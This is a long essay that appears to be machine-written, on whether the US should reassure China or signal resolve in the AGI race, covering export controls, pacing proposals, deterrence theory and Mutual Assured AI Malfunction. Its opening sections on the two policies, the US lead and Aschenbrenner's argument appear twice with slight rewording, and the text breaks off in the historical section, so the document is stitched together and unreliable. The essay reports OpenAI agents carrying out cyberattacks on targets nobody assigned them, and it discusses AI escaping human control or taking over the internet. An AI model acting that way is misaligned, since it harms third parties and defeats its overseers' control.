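# Should the US reassure China about its AGI intentions or signal determination to win?

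## The two policies and who supports them

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both treat it as a source of economic and military power. Several American companies are openly working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase in a White House document may not mean anything that advanced.) A country that got there well ahead of its rival might hold a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to impose its will on the other. American officials, company heads and scholars disagree about what Washington should tell Beijing in the meantime.

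Some want the United States to signal resolve by convincing China, through words and actions, that America will win and that nobody can stop it. Others want reassurance, which means convincing China that America will not use its AI to dominate or attack it. Hardly anyone in the debate argues about signals directly. They argue about chips, laboratories and treaties, and Beijing infers American intentions from the resulting policies. For example, a ban on chip sales slows Chinese laboratories however Beijing interprets it, and a supporter may care only about that effect, but the ban also gives Beijing evidence about American aims.

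The main tool of resolve is export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They target compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. A declared goal of winning is another tool, and a government-backed national AGI project would be too. Reassurance starts with talks, either between governments or in "Track II" form, where scholars, scientists and former officials meet without government authority. The next steps are agreed limits on what each side builds, including pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development), and then verification, the inspections and technical checks by which one state could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. Many people want some of each policy, so the labels "hawk" and "dove" describe them poorly.

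### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead in AI models is short as of December 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both figures compare released systems. American companies hold back stronger ones, and Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary too, so nobody outside the companies knows the gap between the two countries' best systems.

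America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also cites an estimate that America would have about eleven times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for those controls, so its choice of figures calls for some caution. It says the lead in models is smaller because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and "distil" American models by training their own on the outputs.

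### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most complete case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency and judged AGI plausible by 2027. Many copies of an AGI, doing AI research themselves, might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and reach superintelligence soon after. A lead of a few months at the start of that process could become a much larger advantage by the end.

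The military step in Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition a generation ahead in technology destroyed the Iraqi army with few losses of its own. If superintelligence packs decades of weapons research into a few years, a country one to three years ahead would have a similar advantage over its rival. Aschenbrenner expected this advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and better defences might stop missiles, leaving the weaker side unable to deter an attack.

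Aschenbrenner therefore wanted America to be first, and he wanted a comfortable lead for the sake of safety. When two rivals are level, he argued, neither dares stop to check whether its own systems are under control, because a delay of a few months could lose it the race. A country two years ahead can spend part of that time on the problem. He also distrusted arms control between equals, because either side could break the agreement, rush through the last stage of development and win before the other had time to respond.

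Reassurance comes at the end of his plan. Once it is clear that America will win, he would have Washington promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for China accepting non-proliferation and safety rules. He expects that China would negotiate because it had no better option, and that the offer would make it less tempted to launch a last attack on the American effort. (Under the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that same threat of sabotage serves as a deterrent.) The timing seems to me the weak point in an otherwise tight argument.

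## The two policies and who supports them

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both treat it as a source of economic and military power. Several American companies are openly working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase may not have this stronger meaning in a White House document.) A country that got there well ahead of its rival might hold a decisive lead, one large enough to impose its will on the other. American officials, company heads and scholars disagree about what Washington should tell Beijing in the meantime.

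Some people want the United States to signal resolve by convincing China, through words and actions, that America will win and cannot be stopped. Others want it to reassure China that America will not use its AI to dominate or attack it. Most of the debate is about chips, laboratories and treaties, and hardly anyone argues about signals directly. But Beijing still infers American aims from the resulting policies. A ban on chip sales, for example, slows Chinese laboratories whatever Beijing infers from it, and a supporter of the ban may care only about that effect.

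The main tool of resolve is export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They are meant to limit China's compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. Other tools include a government-backed national AGI project and a declared goal of winning. Reassurance can start with talks, either between governments or in "Track II" form, where scholars, scientists and former officials meet without government authority. It can then extend to agreed limits on what each side builds, including pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development), and then to verification, the inspections and technical checks that would let one state tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. Many people want some of each policy, so the labels "hawk" and "dove" describe them poorly.

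### How far ahead the United States is

As of December 2026, American AI models have a short lead over Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long. Both figures compare released systems. American companies hold back stronger ones, and some Chinese companies now keep their best models proprietary, so the gap between the two countries' best systems is not publicly known.

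America's lead is much larger when measured in chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of the American chipmaker Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate in the paper gives America about eleven times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for those controls, which is a reason to treat its choice of figures with some care. It says China trails by less in models than in chips because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

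### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most complete case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency and judged AGI plausible by 2027. He argued that a great many copies of an AGI could then work on AI research, and might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and soon produce superintelligence. A lead of a few months at the start of that process could become a far larger advantage by the end.

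Aschenbrenner's military argument relies on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition a generation ahead in technology destroyed the Iraqi army with few losses. If superintelligence compresses decades of weapons research into a few years, a country one to three years ahead would have a similar advantage over its rival. He expected this advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and better defences might stop missiles, leaving the weaker side without a working nuclear deterrent.

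Aschenbrenner thought America had to be first, and by a comfortable margin, for the sake of safety. He argued that when two rivals are level, neither dares stop to check whether its own systems are under control, because a delay of a few months could lose it the race. A country two years ahead can spend part of that time working on control. He distrusted arms control between equals for a similar reason, because either side could break out of the agreement, rush through the last stage of development and win before the other could respond.

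Reassurance comes at the end of his plan. Once it was clear that America would win, Washington would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to give it a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for Chinese acceptance of non-proliferation and safety rules. China would negotiate because it had no better option, and the offer would make it less tempted to launch a last attack on the American effort. (The proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction uses that same threat of sabotage as a deterrent.) The plan's weakness is its timing. Washington would make its promise just when it had the most power to break it, and China would hear for years that it was going to lose before it received any offer.

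In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security side of relations with China, published its annual recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a programme to race to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year government contracts, and the Pentagon would give the AI industry's orders top priority for supplies. But Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution scholar, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal (Chan 2026). The committee, chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar, had titled that hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

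Other hawks focus more on chips than on a national project. David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, testified to the Senate that "America must win the AI race with China" and treated export controls as the means (Feith 2026). Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, gave senators a similar picture (Chhabra 2025). He described a Chinese leadership that knows it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to "catch up and surpass us". On that reading, reassurance would have little effect because Beijing is driven by ambition rather than fear.

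Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a simple case for winning in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post article of July 2024. He described two possible futures, one in which America and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power, and said there was no third. His position was more complicated by September 2026, when he and Elon Musk both responded favourably to a call for slower development from the head of Anthropic (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

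### Amodei's path from entente to pacing

The views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, matter more than most because he has argued for both policies and still does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny adversaries the same hardware. The coalition would then use its lead to pressure adversaries through military superiority and to attract others by sharing AI's benefits with a growing group of countries, until even the holdouts were better off joining.

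A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still lead, but it would have no time for this if the two countries were level. He favored export controls because they would extend America's lead by slowing China, whereas speeding up American development would use up the time needed for safety. He doubted that China would cooperate, though he thought America should try. He said compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone could change the situation, but he thought nobody had it yet.

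Anthropic turned this into a programme in its policy papers. In a submission to the Trump administration, it said the "strategic window" for export controls was open now, because it expected powerful AI perhaps by 2027. In its May 2026 paper, it called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To get it, Anthropic wanted Washington to close the smuggling and foreign data-centre loopholes, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, democracies have that lead, and China doesn't match new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, and every company feels pressure to skip safety work. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and says they go best when America is far ahead.

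Then, in September, came the call to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a swarm with greater capabilities and similar faults could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

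- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, which Anthropic committed to at once
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies
- an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how hard compliance is to verify

Amodei's change of position is real, and it follows from what he told ChinaTalk. He judged that the evidence he had asked for had started to arrive, so it was time to use the lead. His view of China did not change. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critical reading of the essay, notes that under its governing condition, democracies can slow only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, repeated the plan, paired coordination with China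 with "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backed three bills before Congress: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, but the US lead in released models is only three to seven months. If his rule holds, the US cannot gain a year by slowing down alone, unless its unreleased models are much further ahead than its public ones. Either chip controls have to widen the gap first or China has to slow down too, which explains why he supports both policies. Pursuing both means asking Beijing for restraint while doing everything possible to keep it behind. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign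 ministry first responded to the September proposal by calling it "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this response to the current rivalry and expect it could soften if Chinese companies start to see the same dangers in their own models.

American critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the race either by owning the freely downloadable model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that pacing endangers both. Inspections before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model don't fit open-weight models, which anyone may copy and alter. China already leads in these models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. This criticism of the release rules is fair. Amodei has an answer on superintelligence, since he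 caps the slowdown to keep China from getting ahead, but the cap depends on an accurate estimate of the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its best safety practice is far from adequate. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

### The case for reassurance

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the entente proposal within days. The institute had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it sponsored a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark's essay, *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), disputes a premise that Aschenbrenner and Amodei share, that the winner of the race gets to use what it has built. The essay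 argues that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. Unless someone finds a way in time, the first country to build AGI will lose control of it, and everyone else will suffer the same consequences. Tegmark called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner would be no better off than the loser.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that are powerful enough to cure diseases or run factories but that people can reliably control. Each government would set binding safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines, and AGI would fail them until somebody could show how to control it. The plan does not require Washington and Beijing to trust each other at the start, because each has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building something that could overthrow it. Once both had such rules, they would share an interest in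 stopping third parties from building it too.

Amodei replies that he believes developers can build AI safely, and in the November essay he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also told ChinaTalk that the arguments for catastrophe were good enough to worry him but nowhere near good enough to make two superpowers give up the technology. The attacks by OpenAI's agents, which he later gave as a reason for slowing down, weaken that second reply. But compliance with Tegmark's plan would be hard to verify. Tool AI and AGI come out of similar chips and training runs, so a government that kept its own rules would still want to know whether the other was keeping them, and the science of verification, as Leicht and Singer say, is nascent. So the two men differ mainly over how likely control is to fail. Someone who thinks the chance is high should prefer Tegmark's bargain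 even with poor verification, because if control fails, a Chinese victory would be no worse than an American one.

One argument for reassurance does not depend on the risk of losing control of AI. Bauschard grants that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he suggests that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to move against Taiwan or the American AI effort while it still could. Anthropic's paper, by contrast, describes such a lead as a "powerful deterrent to aggression".

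Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and at Brookings ask for much less than Tegmark does. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at Carnegie, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He argues that each country will make its own systems safer if it thinks that serves its own security, and that talks can help it do so. The two sides could exchange methods for testing whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators. Some of that knowledge also helps in building dangerous models. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that America should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

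Sheehan insists on keeping chips out of safety talks. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for looser export controls, he thinks America should walk away, because safety work done as a grudging concession won't be any good. He doesn't ask either side to trust the other's intentions. He argues that dialogue can show each government whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, so that neither has to simply assume its rival is reckless. In September, he and Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden administration, took the same position in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026). They accept that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but find plenty for them to discuss.

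The Brookings proposals look much the same. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan suggests that the two governments share a narrow range of information about real-world threats and set up an emergency hotline, so that during an AI-enabled attack each could quickly find out whether the other was responsible. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would limit the official dialogue to sharing technical practices in areas such as cybersecurity and reliability, with no negotiations and no discussion of export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the talks to address the harder subject of humans losing control of frontier models.

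These proposals address accidents and misunderstandings. If China accepted all of them, its officials would know more about American safety testing and have a number to call in a crisis, but they would learn nothing about whether the US intends to use a decisive lead against China. Sheehan acknowledges this when he sets trust aside. Most of the people whom Washington counts as favouring engagement are therefore not offering China reassurance about domination, and they would leave in place the chip controls that Beijing sees as containment.

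In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) do consider what China would want in return. They judge that China will never sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one. This follows Aschenbrenner's order of events, except that the offer comes earlier, while China still has something to bargain with.

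## What theories of deterrence and trust predict

International relations scholars have long debated whether threats make a rival back down or make it more dangerous. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two standard answers in a 1976 book. In his deterrence model, wars start because an ambitious state thinks the countries in its way are too weak or unwilling to fight. Concessions then backfire because the ambitious state takes them as proof of weakness. In his spiral model, wars start because states that mainly want to be safe mistake each other for aggressors. Each arms itself out of fear, the other sees hostile aims, and threats frighten both further. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, a policy that works under one model often does harm under the other, so a government that chooses the wrong policy can cause the war it hoped to prevent.

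American hawks such as Chhabra mostly assume the deterrence model, under which an American offer to slow down would only give Beijing time to catch up. Supporters of reassurance assume that Beijing mainly fears domination, so chip bans and talk of winning push it to build faster. China might start a crash programme to build AGI out of either ambition or fear, so Washington could not infer China's aims from the programme alone. It would learn more from China's reaction to American restraint, but hawks can fairly object that restraint would give up part of the US lead.

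The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* argues that even contented states find it hard to cooperate because no authority stands above them. The dilemma is worst when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones, and it is severe for AI. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that can be used to design vaccines can probably be used to design weapons too.

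### Why a shift in power can start a war

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have explained how war can also start when neither side has misjudged the other. Because fighting is destructive, there is normally some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to war. But such a bargain can fail when both expect one of them to become much stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it will leave the other what it has now, but once it is stronger it could demand more, and nobody could enforce the promise. The other state can foresee this and may launch a preventive attack, using force now because it expects to be weaker later. This is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when one will later have the power and a reason to break it.

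Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any country a decisive lead, but point out that a rival might act merely because it fears one. A government that expected America to threaten its country's survival might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop America.

An illustrative example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that China attacks if

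a − c > s − d × r × q

The left side is the value of attacking now, where a is the share of the stakes that China expects to get by attacking and c is what it would lose by doing so. The right side is the value of waiting, where s is China's present share and d is what it would lose if America used a decisive lead against it. China assigns probability r to the American lead becoming decisive, and probability q to America using such a lead against it. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the numbers below are invented.

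Suppose a and s are both 0.5 and d is 0.4. If the attack itself would do 0.2 of harm to China, China does better by attacking than by waiting once r × q exceeds 0.5. If that harm is 0.4, attacking is never better than waiting, even if China is certain on both counts.

| Situation | c | r | q | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.33 | wait |
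| America boasts of a coming decisive lead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | attack |
| Same boast, but attacking costs more | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | wait |
| Lead still looks decisive, but reassurance works | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | wait |

Deterrence raises c, and reassurance lowers q. Boasting about a decisive lead raises r, and it may also raise q, since a country that talks about dominating its rivals sounds more likely to do it. Signaling resolve can therefore discourage an attack or encourage one. Convincing China that an attack would fail and bring heavy retaliation raises c and lowers a, while convincing it that American AI will soon be overwhelming makes waiting look worse. Washington can send the first message without the second. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that America can preserve a general technological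 advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

The claim that attack "never pays" holds only if d is no bigger than c. A Chinese government that expected a decisive American lead to end its rule would put d much higher. With d at 0.5, an attack would be worthwhile even with c at 0.4, once r × q exceeded 0.8. The example also gives China only two choices, when it could instead spy, copy, sabotage or bargain.

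Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, stresses that beliefs matter more than facts, because fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. He lists three ways to avert a preventive attack: protecting AI facilities so that it would fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance and rewards. Rewards such as sharing technology would raise s in the example by making the present situation worth keeping.

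### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expect a superpower to disable a rival's AI project before the project produces a decisive lead, and they expect fear of this to deter states from seeking such a lead. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

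They argue that a state that builds superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. A rival government that expects either outcome has a strong reason to interfere, and its options range from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. Data centres are hard to protect. Building the largest ones deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at them.

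Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China would see it by satellite and would not wait quietly for Washington to dictate terms. In the worked example, covert sabotage is an attack with a low c, so a bid for dominance could provoke it even if China had serious doubts about r and q. They want both governments to make clear what would provoke sabotage, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish an ordinary chatbot service from a bid for superintelligence.

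RAND researchers have disputed almost every step of this argument. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he made earlier with two colleagues. He thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses at length. AI improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, and Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Iskander Rehman and other RAND colleagues add that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy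 it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose "intelligence recursion" as a threshold, meaning the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the line is. In response to Rehman, they argue that a country that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that it might at least avoid the methods most likely to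 provoke sabotage.

The reply about visibility is fair, but it shows only that the danger exists anyway, not that announcing a readiness to sabotage reduces it. The proposed threshold has also become harder to use. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI merely assists, and Amodei reported in September that AI was already speeding up research across the industry. A laboratory could move from assistance to autonomy over many months without any single event that a foreign spy could report. The threshold might still work if inspectors were inside the laboratories, but its success would then depend mostly on the inspections.

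Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the US back up the promise by hiding, dispersing and hardening its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Hardening raises c and lowers a, which is what a defender wants. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could mistake heavy fortification for preparation for a bid for dominance, which would raise r and q too. This is the security dilemma again, and whether China makes that mistake probably depends on whether America hardens its facilities before or after reassuring China about what goes on inside them.

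### How decisive would a lead be?

All of this assumes that AI could give one country a decisive lead, or at least that Beijing thinks so. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great powers, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies Chinese AI, are sceptical of the usual picture of a race, stressing how slowly new technology spreads through an economy and how many weaknesses China still has. On this view, a country gains power from AI mostly by using it in its factories, offices and armed forces, and only a little by being first to build a model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" and criticises the idea of a sprint to AGI.

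Mazarr adds that progress will be uneven, because even a brilliant AI scientist has to wait for experiments, and somebody has to manufacture what it designs. Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND collection, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, without being able to rehearse realistically, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, r should be low, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War fails in the most important respect, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

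Recent progress weakens some of this case. AI that speeds up AI research makes a sudden jump in capability more plausible than it looked when models only helped people write code. It is also harder to argue that China's models are weak when they are only months behind US models. But it still takes time for a better model to produce a better army, and China is still short of chips, which limits how many copies of a model its companies and soldiers can run. So the case for slow diffusion still holds for military and economic power, but it is now a poor guide to how fast the models themselves will improve.

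A contributor to Lawfare argues that military technology has always spread quickly between rivals able to build it, and that AI should spread even faster. The leader could then secure a lasting win only by using its temporary advantage to disable the other side permanently. A short gap between models ought to comfort China, since most leads would fade before they became decisive. But it also gives China a reason to worry about an American government that thinks it has a brief chance to win for good.

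### Can China believe an American promise?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory of reassurance around costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take. A state that gives up something useful for conquest gives its rival some reason to think it isn't planning one. Words alone are weaker evidence because a hostile state can easily offer the same assurances.

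A decisive lead makes such signals much harder to find. Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first is that China may learn something from an act about how America behaves while constrained, but little about how it would behave once free of those constraints. The second is that intentions change. Presidents leave office, and even officials who made a promise in good faith might be tempted to break it once they held overwhelming power.

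Patell and Guest conclude that the US cannot prove its good faith simply by spending money or resources. In Kydd's theory, such spending reassures only if a peaceful state is more willing to do it than a hostile one. But an America that planned to dominate China would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful America would, because it could carry out its plan later. It would therefore spend just as much.

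A public promise is better in principle because it penalizes America only if America breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they gained from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think deposits are more promising. America could place assets in escrow, recover them if it kept its word and forfeit them if it didn't. But the deposit would have to be worth more to America than domination, and a deposit that seems huge today might seem small to a country with superintelligence.

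The most ambitious proposal is to build American AI that is incapable of helping anyone dominate other countries, or that refuses to help no matter who asks. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also need to know that the US had no secret system without the safeguard, and that a safe model would not help build an unsafe successor. A general scientific AI could still invent a dangerous weapon, even if it took no part in using the weapon.

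The remaining option is for America to give up part of its lead. If Washington let China stay close enough in compute that neither side could pull away, this would lower r and require much less trust, since China would not have to believe anything about American intentions after the race. Patell and Guest treat a deliberate balance of this kind as an alternative to restraint. The approach has a serious drawback, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to use that same lead as time to make AI safe. It also assumes that China's aims are defensive.

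Weaker measures may still be worth taking, because China doesn't need complete reassurance. In the worked example, with c at 0.2 and r at 0.8, China waits as long as q is below 0.625. If r is below 0.5, it waits even if it is certain that America is hostile. Patell and Guest also note that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust America only until it does. So several modest steps might together be enough, such as regular talks, rules about who may use the most powerful systems, and commitments to sovereignty in the documents that set out how a model should behave.

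Their argument relies on Chinese uncertainty, which keeps r and q below 1. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, sees uncertainty as the main danger, because governments that cannot judge each other's capabilities are likely to miscalculate. Both can be right, because doubt about AI makes a deliberate preventive attack less attractive on average but also raises the chance that one side will misjudge the other in a crisis.

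### A deal with a threat behind it

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that self-interest could lead the US and China to an agreement. Their March 2025 paper, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, was prompted by DeepSeek's R1 and argues that near-equality should make both countries want to stop racing. A country that is sure to win has good reason to race. If it could well lose and end up permanently dominated, the race is worth less to it and the outcomes are more extreme. In the Lawfare version, they write that two countries averse to that risk should become less willing to race the more evenly matched they appear.

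By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib no longer relied on equality alone and wanted any offer backed by the threat of throttling. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, and figures in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) show why that prospect would worry Beijing even if both sides slowed down equally. America has about nine times China's AI compute, and as models improve, extra chips increasingly act as extra researchers and workers. Equal limits on the models would leave that advantage in place. A deal that China could accept would therefore have to include concessions on chips or a share in what American AI produces, but most supporters of pacing want to tighten the chip controls.

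A threat to throttle China's AI industry would give Beijing a reason to accept a deal to slow down. Without the threat, China could turn down the deal, let American companies slow themselves, and use the time to catch up. If Washington could restrict China's access to chips, foreign data centres or other things its AI industry needs, refusing would mean falling further behind. The threat has to be conditional, because China would gain nothing by agreeing if America would restrict it anyway. Beijing must also believe that the restrictions would stay off once it had slowed down, which is a smaller version of the commitment problem.

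The main weakness is that China can apply economic pressure in return. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Beijing extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony while keeping the option to retaliate against further chip rules. Each government might then expect the other to give way first, and the AI race would continue during the trade war.

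Carrying out the threat could also make an attack more likely, because throttling lowers s, China's present share. At the starting point in the table, China waits because waiting is worth 0.33 and attacking is worth 0.30. If throttling cut s from 0.5 to 0.45 and the gain from attacking stayed the same, waiting would be worth about 0.28, and China would attack.

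## What history, wargames and scenarios suggest

In the early 1960s, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and China was close to its first bomb, American officials had to decide whether to attack China's weapons programme before it could change the balance of power. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs what happened from declassified documents.

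President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the Soviet ambassador about joint action, while the CIA and the Pentagon studied air strikes and raids by Taiwanese commandos. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

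In the autumn of 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first to work out how much a Chinese bomb would matter. He concluded that it would leave the balance of power in Asia much as it was, because America could devastate China and China could not reach America. In April 1964 he assessed an attack on China's nuclear facilities. He found that the United States might not know where all the targets were, and that a successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and in the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. That September President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better to let the test happen than to attack unprovoked. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

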